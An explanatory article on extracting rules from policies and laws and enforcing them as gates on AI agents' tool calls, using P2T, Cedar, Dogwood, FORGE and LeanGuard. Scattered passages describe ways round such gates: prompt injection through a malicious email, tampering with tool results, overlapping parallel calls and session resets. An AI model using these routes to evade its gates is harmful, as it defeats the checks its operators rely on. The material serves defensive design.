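| Scope: context | Marketing |
| Hazard | A patient agrees to marketing without knowing that a third party pays for it |
| Conditions | The marketing needs an authorisation and involves financial remuneration from a third party, as defined in 164.501 |
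| Exceptions | Face-to-face communication with the patient; a promotional gift of nominal value |
| Requirement | The authorisation must state that remuneration is involved |
| Severity | High |
| Testable | Yes, because the statement is either on the form or missing |
| Evidence signals | Data check of the form; log check that the form came before the use of the data |
| Evidence | The authorisation |

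The payment rule is a single sentence in the regulation, but several entries in its record come from elsewhere. The exceptions are in the preceding sentence, and the definition of remuneration is in another section. The severity is not in the text, so someone has to choose it. The preceding sentence, which requires the authorisation, also needs its own record.

Datla and colleagues' short label for this rule is that marketing payment must be disclosed. An engineer who saw only the label might look for a disclosure in the marketing email, but the regulation is about the authorisation form.

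Anyone who reuses the schema should get the full version, because the shortened one in the paper's appendix lacks the fields for conditions and exceptions described in the main text and rejects additional fields.

### What P2T produced, and at what cost

Datla and colleagues report 427 unique rules after removing duplicates from 522. Their four named documents account for 385 of the 427. The other 42 appear to come from an unnamed fifth source that the paper lists among its annotated sets.

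| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Clauses in human sample | Coverage | Span F1 | Field match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 117 | 43.6% | 33 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 43 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2 | 140 | 75.0% | 71 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.30 |

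The model tagged about 62 percent of the rules across the four documents as testable. Far fewer suit the simplest kind of test, in which someone sends the agent a prompt and reads the answer. Only 45 of the 385 rules had inputs and outputs listed as evidence, and none of those came from the AI Act. A company testing the Act's requirements will mostly look at logs, configurations and documents.

Processing the four documents cost about $20 in total and took half an hour to three hours per document. Datla and colleagues estimate that an experienced person needs five to eight minutes per rule, or 32 to 51 hours for the same 385 rules.

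P2T does save time, but these figures overstate how much because they exclude the time needed to review its output. At three minutes per rule, the review would take about 19 hours, plus the time to look for rules that P2T missed.

### How closely the rules match human ones

Datla and colleagues write that the generated rules "closely match strong human baselines". To test this, two people independently wrote out the rules from a sample of clauses, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

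Agreement between the two people, corrected for chance, was 0.83 out of 1 on whether a span contained a rule and 0.76 on whether the rule was testable. They agreed less on whom the rule applied to (0.63) and what hazard it addressed (0.64), fields that even trained people find hard to fill in consistently.

*Span F1* measures whether P2T found the right clauses. It combines precision *P*, the share of P2T's clauses that are also in the human set, with recall *R*, the share of the human set that P2T found:

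F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P2T's F1 scores for finding clauses that impose duties range from 0.75 to 0.84. For example, if a policy has 20 such clauses and the system marks 16 clauses, 14 of them correctly, precision is 14/16, recall is 14/20 and F1 is 0.78. But a clause counts as found if a rule cites it, even if the rule states the opposite of what the clause says.

The *field match* compares the contents of the rules. For actor, data domain and context, P2T scores 1 if its list shares at least one item with the human list and 0 otherwise. For the other fields, including the requirement itself, a language model rates the similarity from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.24 to 0.30, which is weak.

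The low scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat, partly because two correct descriptions of a hazard can use different words. The accuracy of the testability labels also equals coverage in all four documents, which suggests that a missed clause counts as zero. If the field match works the same way, the score on the clauses that P2T did find would be about 0.34 to 0.44. Still, the claim of a close match holds at best for locating clauses, and a company also needs the content to be right.

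Coverage is the share of human-identified clauses for which P2T produced at least one rule. For the AI Act it was 0.55, so nine of the 20 clauses had no rule. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.75. The reported F1 of 0.79 for the Act is inconsistent with this coverage. Under the paper's definitions, coverage equals recall, and a recall of 0.55 limits F1 to at most 0.71, even with perfect precision. Coverage is therefore the safer number to use for planning.

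Actual coverage could be even lower, because the annotators worked on clauses that P2T's own filter had selected. Any duty the filter missed is also missing from the human set.

A better model improves the results. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini covered 93 percent of the clauses with a field match of 0.36, and adding the judge and repair steps raised these figures to 94 percent and 0.39. The figures correspond to a set of 71 clauses, so the comparison probably used only the Microsoft standard.

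With the older GPT-4o-mini, judging and repair raised the overall field match from 0.25 to 0.29, but coverage fell from 89 to 80 percent. The match on the requirement field, arguably the most important one, fell from 0.40 to 0.27. A company should therefore test a repair step on its own model before relying on it.

Both models are now well behind the best available. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a study of a similar pipeline, found that large proprietary models performed best at extraction. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), an overview of computational tools for regulation, describes recent models as significantly more reliable at extracting structure from regulatory text. It also calls for shared benchmarks and expert-annotated collections, without which it is hard to tell how much reliability has improved.

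### The HIPAA trial

Datla and colleagues also tested whether extracted rules change an assistant's behaviour. They chose three HIPAA rules: use health information only as HIPAA permits, never use genetic information for underwriting, and disclose payment for marketing. They turned these rules into guardrails on the assistant's answers and compared the assistant with an identical one without guardrails.

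Of the 60 prompts, 20 were harmless, 20 had disguised wording and 20 were "compositional", which typically means that they build a forbidden request out of parts. The violation rate here is the share of answers that a model judge marked as breaking a rule.

| Prompts | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2% | 0% |
| Disguised | 58% | 8% |
| Compositional | 42% | 6% |
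| All | 34% | 5% |

Rates such as 58 and 42 percent can't come from a single pass over 20 prompts, which would give only multiples of 5 percent. The paper does not state the number of runs, though five passes, with 100 verdicts per group, would fit the figures. Repeated passes show how much the answers vary, but the trial still covers only 60 prompts.

The drop in the violation rate is too large to be explained by rounding or a few lucky answers. The reason for its size is less clear, because the judge assessed each answer against the extracted rule. If P2T had misread HIPAA, the guardrail and the judge would have shared the mistake, and the violation rate would still have fallen. A lawyer who scored the answers against the regulation itself could have caught such a misreading.

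The results also include no count of false blocks, so it is unclear whether the guarded assistant refused any legitimate requests. The guardrails checked written answers, but an agent can also break a rule through a tool call, such as one that exports a patient list.

### Recurring errors

Datla and colleagues list the recurring types of mistake P2T made but don't count them. P2T softened or dropped qualifiers, assigned rules to the wrong scope, mishandled nested exceptions and confused "may", "should" and "shall". It also made mistakes with unclear timing, rules for several parties at once and conditions outside the span.

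HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard shows why qualifiers matter. Organisations must "make reasonable efforts to limit" health information to the minimum needed for the purpose. Without "reasonable efforts", the rule becomes an absolute duty that nobody can be sure of meeting. The standard also has six exceptions, including disclosure to a health-care provider for treatment. An agent whose rule lacks that exception might withhold part of a record from the doctor treating the patient.

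Exceptions can have exceptions. HIPAA forbids a health plan from making enrolment depend on the patient signing an authorisation. But the plan may require one before enrolment for its underwriting decisions, unless the authorisation covers psychotherapy notes. A model that extracts only the general ban will block lawful requests, and one that misses the second exception will let the plan demand the notes.

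Extracted rules often have the wrong scope because the system misreads who they apply to. Fan and Yao checked 66 extracted obligations by hand and found 63 acceptable, including ten borderline cases. The other three were all sentences of the form "EPA may publish", which give the agency a choice, but the system had treated them as duties of the regulated companies. A system could make the same mistake with a company policy that says "the finance department may request a second quote", turning it into a duty for the purchasing agent.

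The word "may" is difficult to turn into a rule because its meaning varies. Under HIPAA, an organisation "may use or disclose" health information for its own treatment activities, which is a permission, but "may not use or disclose" it without a valid authorisation, which is a prohibition. In ordinary policies, "may" can also mean only that something is possible.

*PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) tested a model on 443 rules from the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. The model correctly labelled 87 percent of the rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, but it mislabelled 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. Under one of the institute's rules, for example, students may live off campus from their second semester. A system that treated this as an obligation would report every student who stayed in a dormitory.

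The model did far worse on lease contracts, where it recognised almost no permissions. Leases often grant a right with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation. It was a small open model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. A simple classifier trained on labelled sentences from the institute's own policies reached 90 percent, so a company that has labelled its policies can train one as an inexpensive check on the model's labels.

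Long sentences are also hard to convert into logic. Kaewsawee and colleagues' system could not turn 92 of the 443 rules into a logical formula, and 66 of those came from a long or compound sentence or a bulleted list. The researchers found that logic could express all 92, so the difficulty was in reading the sentences. Policy owners can help by splitting such sentences when they next revise the document.

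### What automatic checks miss

Most of these errors leave a record that looks correct. A rule that is missing its exception still has a valid form. *Law And Order* (2026), on translating tax law into code, notes that a program can run and still encode a different rule from the law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that some errors show up only when someone runs the finished rule on well-chosen cases.

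A more demanding check translates the formal rule back into prose, formalises that prose and compares the two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applied it to Texas statutes. The check finds many kinds of drift, but it misses a condition dropped in the first translation, because the back-translation lacks it too and the two formal versions match. The researchers also formalised each rule separately and concluded that heavily cross-referenced rules probably need to be given to the model together.

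Some companies use automatic scores to decide which rules a person sees. In *SAGE*, Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) describe one such system at Centific that extracted 3,896 rules from guidelines for data-labelling projects. A model scores each rule from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and completeness. Only the lowest score counts, so clear wording cannot make up for a missing exception. The system automatically accepts rules that score at least 4 on every quality, but it always sends a person the rules it inferred rather than found in the text.

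*GUIDE* (2026) reports that about 71 percent of the rules passed and 29 percent went to reviewers, and that most of the rules sent to reviewers covered the main case but missed edge conditions. The model judge can evidently recognise this error at least some of the time.

It is unclear how many incomplete rules passed, because Sedigin and colleagues had no human reference set and an expert inspected the output for only 10 to 15 of the 120 documents. Their hallucination rate of 3.2 percent includes only rules that don't resemble any sentence in the source, so it can miss a rule that has lost the word "not" but otherwise closely matches its source.

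A company can also test each rule on a known violation before using it. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) do this in *PolicyGuard* for a system at Fujitsu that checks confidentiality agreements against company policy. They found that first drafts of rules could follow the policy's wording too closely, so a model rewrites each draft to describe the effect the policy is meant to prevent. A language model judged agreements correctly 82 percent of the time using the rewritten rules, compared with 76 percent using the original policy.

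They then rewrite a compliant passage so that it breaks the rule, check the violation by hand, and repair the rule if the system misses the violation. This catches rules that never fire. To catch a rule that fires too often, such as one that has lost an exception, a company also needs a passage that the exception permits.

### What a reviewer should check first

A reviewer should start with clauses that have no rule. She or a colleague may notice a wrong rule when reading the list, but she can't tell from the list that a rule is missing. To find missing rules, she can mark the duties in the parts of the document where a violation would do the most harm, before looking at the extracted rules, and then compare the two. In the AI Act sample, nine of the 20 clauses had no rule.

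Confidence scores are a weak substitute for this. *EURO-5K* (2026), a benchmark for finding reporting obligations in EU legislation, recommends sending low-confidence candidates to experts. With precision of 85 to 87 percent, this saves the experts a lot of reading, but they never see some obligations because those were not flagged as candidates.

When checking an extracted rule, the reviewer should have the whole source paragraph open, along with any definitions and sections it refers to. She should check exceptions and conditions first, because models often omit them and a missing one changes what the guardrail blocks. Next she can check who has the duty and whether the text requires, recommends or permits the action. She can usually check the hazard description last, since it seldom determines whether the guardrail allows a tool call.

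## Settling vague terms, exceptions and conflicts

A reviewer can read every clause, definition and exception and still not know what a rule requires. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but people can disagree about whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. A word has core cases, where everyone applies it the same way, and fringe cases, where competent speakers differ.

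In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons for this. People who write rules can't foresee every situation, and they haven't decided what they want in the situations they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles wanted peace and quiet in the park, but may never have weighed that against children's fun with toy cars. A better dictionary definition of "vehicle" would not help, because somebody still has to choose between the two.

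A person enforcing a rule can decide unclear cases as they come up, but an engineer who writes a gate has to decide them in advance, because the gate returns some answer for every tool call. Suppose a policy forbids an agent to send confidential documents to "outsiders", and the engineer's code checks whether the recipient's address belongs to the company's domain. The gate will block documents sent to the freelance accountant who keeps the company's books and allow those sent to a supplier's employee who has a guest account on that domain. The policy's author may not have thought of either person.

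### Why a rule can have several encodings

Some rules use a vague standard, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". For example, a rule might let a customer-service agent offer "reasonable compensation" for a late parcel. A thousand euros for a late paperback is clearly too much, but five and fifteen euros are both defensible, and reading the rule more carefully won't settle the exact amount.

A rule can also rely on what its usual readers already know. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements for Compliance Test* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a New York Stock Exchange rule that lets a certain type of bond order execute only in the "Core Bond Trading Session". Bond traders know the session's hours, but the quoted sentence doesn't give them, so a trading agent's gate has no hours to check the current time against.

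Xue and colleagues' system, RAFT, turns regulations into test cases and flags this rule as untestable. Where possible, RAFT uses a language model to complete such rules or make them more concrete. This saves work, but if the model fills in plausible trading hours, nobody at the company has seen that choice. An engineer should look up the hours in the exchange's rulebook, or ask the policy owner if the missing fact is internal.

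Exceptions and definitions are often in a different document from the rule they apply to. A travel-booking agent's gate might cap hotels at 150 euros a night because the travel policy does, while an annex to a staff agreement lifts the cap during trade fairs. Missing exceptions were among P2T's recurring errors, and people make similar mistakes. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched a programmer look up "dependents" for a bankruptcy rule and land on pages about tax law. The programmer didn't realise that bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

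Two sources can also conflict. A company's careers policy might promise every rejected applicant an explanation, while its legal department forbids giving reasons to anyone who threatens to sue. Lawyers have priority rules for such conflicts: a higher source overrides a lower one, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. These priority rules can themselves conflict. In this example, the legal department's ban is more specific, but the careers policy may be newer.

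*Defeasible logic*, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it, has a notation for exceptions and conflicts. A recruitment agent's rules could look like this:

r: applicant rejected ⇒ give reasons

s: applicant rejected, lawsuit threatened ⇒ do not give reasons

s > r

The last line means that s takes precedence when both rules apply. Without it, the logic yields no conclusion about an applicant who threatens to sue, so the engineer notices that a decision is missing. In an ordinary program, the result may depend on which check the engineer happened to put first.

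Finally, some tests require balancing interests. A company's security agent might receive a request to search an employee's mailbox after a suspected leak. Someone has to weigh the seriousness of the leak and the strength of the evidence against the privacy of the employee and everyone who wrote to her. Code can check that the request includes a reason and an approval, but it can't weigh these interests.

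The bankruptcy clause that Escher and colleagues studied combines several of these problems. It lets a debtor escape certain student debts if repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Most US federal appeals circuits require the debtor to prove three things. The First and Eighth Circuits instead weigh the debtor's resources, necessary expenses and "any other relevant facts and circumstances". An agent that advises debtors needs to know which court will hear the case. It also can't rely on a fixed list of input fields, because no list can cover "any other relevant facts".

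### What happens when people encode the same text

*Rules as code* is the practice of writing laws and regulations as software, alongside the official text or afterwards. A few experiments have measured how much people's encodings of the same rules differ.

Even a rule with an exact number, such as a speed limit, leaves choices open. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed readings from one car's hour-long commute and had each write a program to issue speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

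The programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings above the speed limit were one offence or many. The car also exceeded the limit on hills when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed, which is a reason to allow a margin. A spending limit raises similar questions, since two orders to the same vendor on the same afternoon could count as one purchase or two.

Even people with legal training can encode the same law differently. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia separately encoded the same four sections of the Copyright Act, on exceptions for purposes such as research and parody. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of coders by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number each had written. By this measure, the coders shared about 4 percent of their terms (the true-or-false statements from which they built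 rules) and none of their rules.

The following week, the coders spent two hours agreeing on terms and then separately encoded three other sections. They now shared 58 percent of their terms but only 1 percent of their rules. After the researchers tidied the spelling, tense and structure, the coders shared 17 percent of their rules from the first week and 39 percent from the second.

These figures overstate the disagreement because the comparison matched the text of the coders' rules rather than their results. One coder might write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another might split it into two, with the same result in every case. But some differences concerned the law itself. One coder merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. The experiment had three coders and used different sections each week, so it can't show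 how much the meeting helped.

Escher and colleagues tested whether the finished software gave the right answers. Fifteen teams each built a web tool that asks debtors questions and predicts whether the bankruptcy clause applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. The clause names several types of debt, including debts from fraud, child support and educational funding, and courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment. The researchers tested this clear part of the clause with invented debtors who had more than one type of debt.

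Only two of the fifteen tools handled these debtors correctly, one from the nine programmer teams and one from the six mixed teams. The participants did not notice the errors. The tools also tended to overstate how strict the law is.

The law students had done more research, a median of 31 minutes compared with 7 for the programmers, but much of what they learned never made it into the code. When they explained their designs verbally, their partners repeated them back incorrectly, so they mostly switched to written outlines or flowcharts. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In one team, the programmer found an error, reran the tool with slightly different inputs and declared the error fixed, and the law student agreed to submit the tool.

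Six mixed teams are too few to show that lawyers don't help. The participants were also mostly students with at most five hours, so the study resembles a hackathon more than a bank's compliance project. Still, five of the six teams encoded the clear part of the clause incorrectly, even though their work on that part followed the common recommendation to encode only clear laws and put a lawyer on the team.

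Language models have made similar mistakes. In Digital Government Hub's March 2025 report *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tested GPT-4o on the rules for US food assistance and Medicaid. In one experiment, the model filled in a template of food-assistance rules for three states. It got every income and asset limit wrong without the states' manuals, but got nearly all categories completely right when given passages from them. But when the passages on Georgia's approval period for benefits were missing, it gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the field blank.

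In another experiment, the model wrote a program to decide who must register for work to receive food assistance in Georgia. The researchers tried a short prompt, a detailed prompt, and a sequence in which the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and then wrote the code. The detailed prompt produced the best program, but even that was only partly correct.

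The step-by-step method lost exceptions. The summary included the rule that people aged 51 to 59 must register, but left out the exemptions for those who are unfit for work or care for a child under six. The pseudocode exempted every carer without checking whether they cared for a young child or an incapacitated person, and the final program did not run.

Even a perfect programmer can't know a fact that the text leaves out or a choice that the policy owner hasn't made, so the large improvement in models' coding since GPT-4o doesn't fill these gaps. An engineer who converts rules in several steps should compare each version with the original text, not just with the previous version.

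### How closely models match legal experts

A company might let models settle its vague terms if they reliably reproduced lawyers' judgments. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in October 2025, tested whether they did so for the EU AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, on a subject such as risk management, logs or human oversight. Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

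The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651 out of 1. Much of the disagreement came from one person who tended to give low scores and another who tended to give high ones. Without these two, alpha would have been 0.786. The experts disagreed most about the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5.

Marino and colleagues then gave ten models the same material and compared each model's scores with the experts' median, using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

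κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

*O* is the observed share of excerpts that the model scored *i* and the experts *j*, and *E* is the share expected by chance. Because the weights are squared, a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a kappa of 0.863, and was within one point of the median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, reached 0.624 and scored 54 percent of the excerpts higher than the experts did. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but lowered its agreement with the experts.

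The figures 0.863 and 0.651 do not show that the best model is more reliable than the lawyers, because they are different statistics and taking the median smooths out individual quirks. The median also hides disagreement. For the credit-scoring excerpt, the median is 5, so a model that answers 5 gets full marks, although one of the three experts considered compliance very unlikely. A bank would want to know about that expert's objection before a regulator raises it.

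All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may come closer to the median, which would make them more useful for a first review of documentation. A company would still have to decide what "reasonable compensation" means in its own policy, because that depends on what the company wants to pay.

### Getting a decision from the policy owner

The policy owner can settle questions about vague terms, exceptions and conflicts more easily if someone prepares them. Suppose an agent pays employees' travel expenses, and the policy requires claims to arrive "promptly".

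The first task is to find the competing readings, and a reliable way is to have two people write the rule separately and compare the results. When Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research codes laws for research, two researchers code the same records and a supervisor reviews every difference. They both code every record until they disagree on less than 5 percent. After that, the supervisor assigns only 20 percent for double coding.

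In the expenses example, one person might read "promptly" as within 30 days of the expense and the other as within 30 days of the end of the trip. The next step is to find cases where the two readings give different decisions. A taxi fare from the first week of a six-week trip, claimed the day after the employee returns, is one such case, because only the second reading allows it. A fare claimed the morning after the ride doesn't help, since both readings allow it.

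The policy owner, here the head of finance, then decides the cases. She doesn't have to read code, and she may reject both readings. For example, she might pay the taxi fare but refuse a fare from the first month of a ten-month posting. Both decisions would fit a limit of 30 days after the trip combined with a limit of 90 days after the expense. This new reading needs its own cases too, because it would exclude a hotel bill paid in January for a conference in June, which she probably wants to pay.

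Someone should record the outcome while people still remember the discussion:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Travel policy, section 6: "Employees must submit claims promptly" |
| Readings considered | 30 days from the expense; 30 days from the end of the trip |
| Cases decided | Taxi in week one of a six-week trip: pay. Taxi in month one of a ten-month posting: refuse. Hotel paid in January for June: pay |
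| Decision | Within 30 days of the end of the trip and 90 days of the expense. For advance bookings, the 90 days start on the first day of the trip |
| Reasons | Travellers often can't file claims while away, but finance needs them before it closes the accounts |
| Decided by, and date | Head of finance, 9 November 2026 |
| Reopen if | Finance changes its closing dates |

When an unforeseen case comes up, a colleague can ask whether the reasons for the decision still apply. The date shows which interpretation the agent followed for each transaction. The decided cases can later serve as test cases. Any change to the decision should go through the company's approval process.

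When the rule is a law, the policy owner can only decide which reading the company will follow, and a court or regulator may reject that reading. She therefore needs legal advice, and the record should list the judgments or guidance behind the decision. The strictest reading is often sensible for a ban on disclosing data, but it is less safe when an agent tells people what they are entitled to. A debtor who believed one of the overly strict tools in Escher's study might never have asked for relief.

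Some products help to find the questions. Cisco describes one of its own, Policy Studio, in a post. In its example, a bank wants its assistant to explain how a retirement account works but not to give personal investment advice. The tool flags points that the draft policy leaves unclear, such as whether the ban on recommendations covers hypothetical wording like "if you were investing in bonds today". It also runs the draft on the bank's past chats and groups the results. One group contains 31 replies that the draft allowed, all comparing the historical returns of different investments.

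The policy owner can agree, disagree or dismiss each point, and the tool then rewrites the policy, with worked examples for close cases. Cisco, the vendor, says a policy with ten distinct decisions needs about ten answers, whether the bank supplies 70 chats or 70,000, but gives no measurements to support this. Grouping is also risky because an owner who accepts 31 replies as one pattern may overlook a customer who only wanted to know last year's returns. She should open several chats in each group before answering, and the company should still record her reasons.

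### Who interprets the rule

A serious objection is that encoding a rule hands legal judgment to engineers. Escher and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian system that charged welfare recipients with debts they did not owe. Its developers could have used standards that lawyers and officials had presented, but they prioritised an efficient design that saved the government money. Practical Ethics adds that code can remove useful discretion. A police officer may ignore a driver who is slightly over the limit, but a program will do so only if someone has coded a tolerance into it.

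Defenders of encoding can reply that every deployed agent already follows some reading of its rules. If a company only writes "offer reasonable compensation" in the agent's instructions, the model picks an amount in each conversation and may pick a different one the next day, without anyone having approved either. An encoded rule is at least visible and treats similar customers alike.

The reply is right that a company has to interpret a rule even if it leaves the rule in prose, but that doesn't show that engineers should do the interpreting. Consistency can also do harm, because a wrong reading in code affects every case it covers. An engineer should therefore write down each choice the text didn't settle and put it to the policy owner as a case.

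The owner should also try out the finished gate herself. Finding the main error in Escher's study required no programming, only entering a debtor with two kinds of debt and reading the answer.

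## Compiling rules into checks on tool calls

Once the policy owner has decided what a rule means, an engineer can turn it into a gate. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74 percent of the rules in their three benchmark policies. Writing such a gate is often quick, but checking that it blocks what it should and nothing else is harder, especially when a language model has written the rules.

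### The enforcement loop

A gate sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a tool call, the gate holds it, collects the facts the rules depend on, evaluates the rules, and allows or denies the call. It logs the decision either way.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gate as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the rules sit outside the agent's code, so a compliance team can change them without modifying the agent. AWS's security blog explains that once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits.

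Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The agent calls the cancellation tool with the booking number. The gate looks up when the customer booked, which cabin the ticket is for and whether any of the flights have departed. If the rules allow the cancellation, the gate passes the call to the tool. Otherwise it returns an error that names the rule, and the agent can try something else or explain the refusal to the customer.

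The facts a check uses have to come from sources that the agent can't write to. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a malicious email convinces the agent that the user has approved a transfer, the agent's claim has no effect on the gate. An attacker can still get past the gate by influencing tool results. For instance, if a rule allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, a fraudster could qualify by sending the account a small payment.

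Many policy languages return only "allow" or "deny", so a rule that requires approval has to deny the call until a person approves it. The gate denies the call because an approval is missing, a person approves it through a channel the agent doesn't control, and the agent repeats the call. The approval should cover only that call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that ties each confirmation to the exact action and arguments and accepts it only once.

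Single-use approvals can block legitimate retries. In one of Yu and colleagues' test runs, a customer confirmed a booking, but the tool call failed because of a formatting error. The gate had already used up the confirmation, so it blocked the agent's retry. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it handed the conversation to a human instead.

The log should contain the call, the facts, the rule and the decision. It is also useful for trying out new rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode, in which the gateway records what a rule would have decided but does not block any calls.

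### A rule in Cedar

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for authorisation (deciding who may do what to which resource). AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that a decision typically takes less than a millisecond.

The airline policy that Hong and colleagues analysed contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." An engineer might write it in Cedar like this:

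```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"update_reservation_flights",
  resource is Reservation
)
when { resource.cabin == "basic_economy" };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, here the agent. The action is the tool call, and the resource is the reservation. A `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. Cedar also denies any request that no rule permits, so the airline also needs a `permit` rule for changes to other reservations.

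Cedar's validator compares the rule with a schema, which lists the actions, the resource types and their attributes. It would reject the rule if reservations had no `cabin` attribute, but it would accept a misspelt value such as "basic-economy", because `cabin` can hold any text. The rule would then never block anything.

The toolkit announced in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* includes a symbolic compiler, which turns policies into formulas for an SMT solver, the kind of program that P2T used to find conflicting rules. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains that the compiler can determine whether one policy permits only requests that another also permits. This check covers every request the schema allows, including those no one thought to test. If the first policy permits a request that the second denies, the compiler returns a counterexample. An engineer who edits a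 policy can use this to check that the new version permits nothing the old one denied.

Neither the validator nor the symbolic compiler can determine on its own whether the rule matches what the airline wants. The airline's policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the upgrade goes through the tool that the rule restricts, so the rule above would refuse it. The validator would accept the rule, and the symbolic compiler could find the mistake only if someone had written a correct version to compare it with.

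### Rules that need a memory

Cedar evaluates each request by itself, so it can't enforce a rule like "look up a reservation before cancelling it" unless other software supplies the history. Limits on running totals also require that history, because ten transfers can each be below a limit that their sum exceeds.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for such rules. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood adds conditions on earlier events. With the names shortened, the lookup rule could be:

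```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"cancel_reservation",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"get_reservation"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.reservation_id: context.input.reservation_id
  }
};
```

This rule permits a cancellation only if the agent successfully looked up the same reservation within the past hour. It requires a `response` in the history, which the gateway records only when a tool returns successfully. If no rule permits the lookup, the history never contains that response and the agent can't cancel anything.

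Dogwood can also count events, add up amounts and require that something has not happened since an earlier event. In an example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a rule forbids any transfer that would bring the total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more. The gateway allows two transfers of 1,000 and denies the third.

InfoQ (2026) points out that agents send tool calls in parallel, so a policy that works for calls in sequence can fail when they overlap. For example, a rule might limit each approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval. If the agent sends two transfers at once, neither has completed when the gateway checks the other, and both could go through. AWS recommends waiting for each response before sending a call that depends on it, but an agent may not wait. LeanGuard avoids this problem by recording each call before the tool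 runs.

Dogwood's memory is also limited to one session and at most 24 hours. The software calling the gateway supplies the session identifier, and AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session. A daily or monthly budget is therefore safer in the payment system's database, which can give the gate the current total.

InfoQ adds that Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on policies with temporal conditions. An engineer should keep a rule in plain Cedar if it doesn't need the history.

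### Datalog, generated code and Lean

Some rules concern how information reached an action. A company may want to stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read both a confidential file and an untrusted document that could contain hidden instructions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for such rules. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research:

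```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule denies any action that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Other rules mark an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event, however long the chain of dependencies. FORGE errs on the side of caution by treating each of the model's messages as dependent on everything in its conversation history, so an agent that has read an untrusted document and a secret one could no longer email outsiders, even about something unrelated.

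ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates ordinary code for each tool. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a language model also writes examples that follow or violate the policy, and ToolGuard regenerates the code until it passes tests based on those examples. Code can express almost any check, and most engineers can read it. But if the model misunderstands the policy, the code and the tests may contain the same mistake. Zwerdling and colleagues scored the code with a separate set of 61 hand-written tests.

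Lean is a language for writing programs together with proofs that a computer checks. LeanGuard's rules can refer to the current data and to earlier events. Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate's decisions always match the formal definition of their policy language. For example, if a rule requires an earlier lookup of an order, the gate can't allow the call unless the recorded history contains that lookup.

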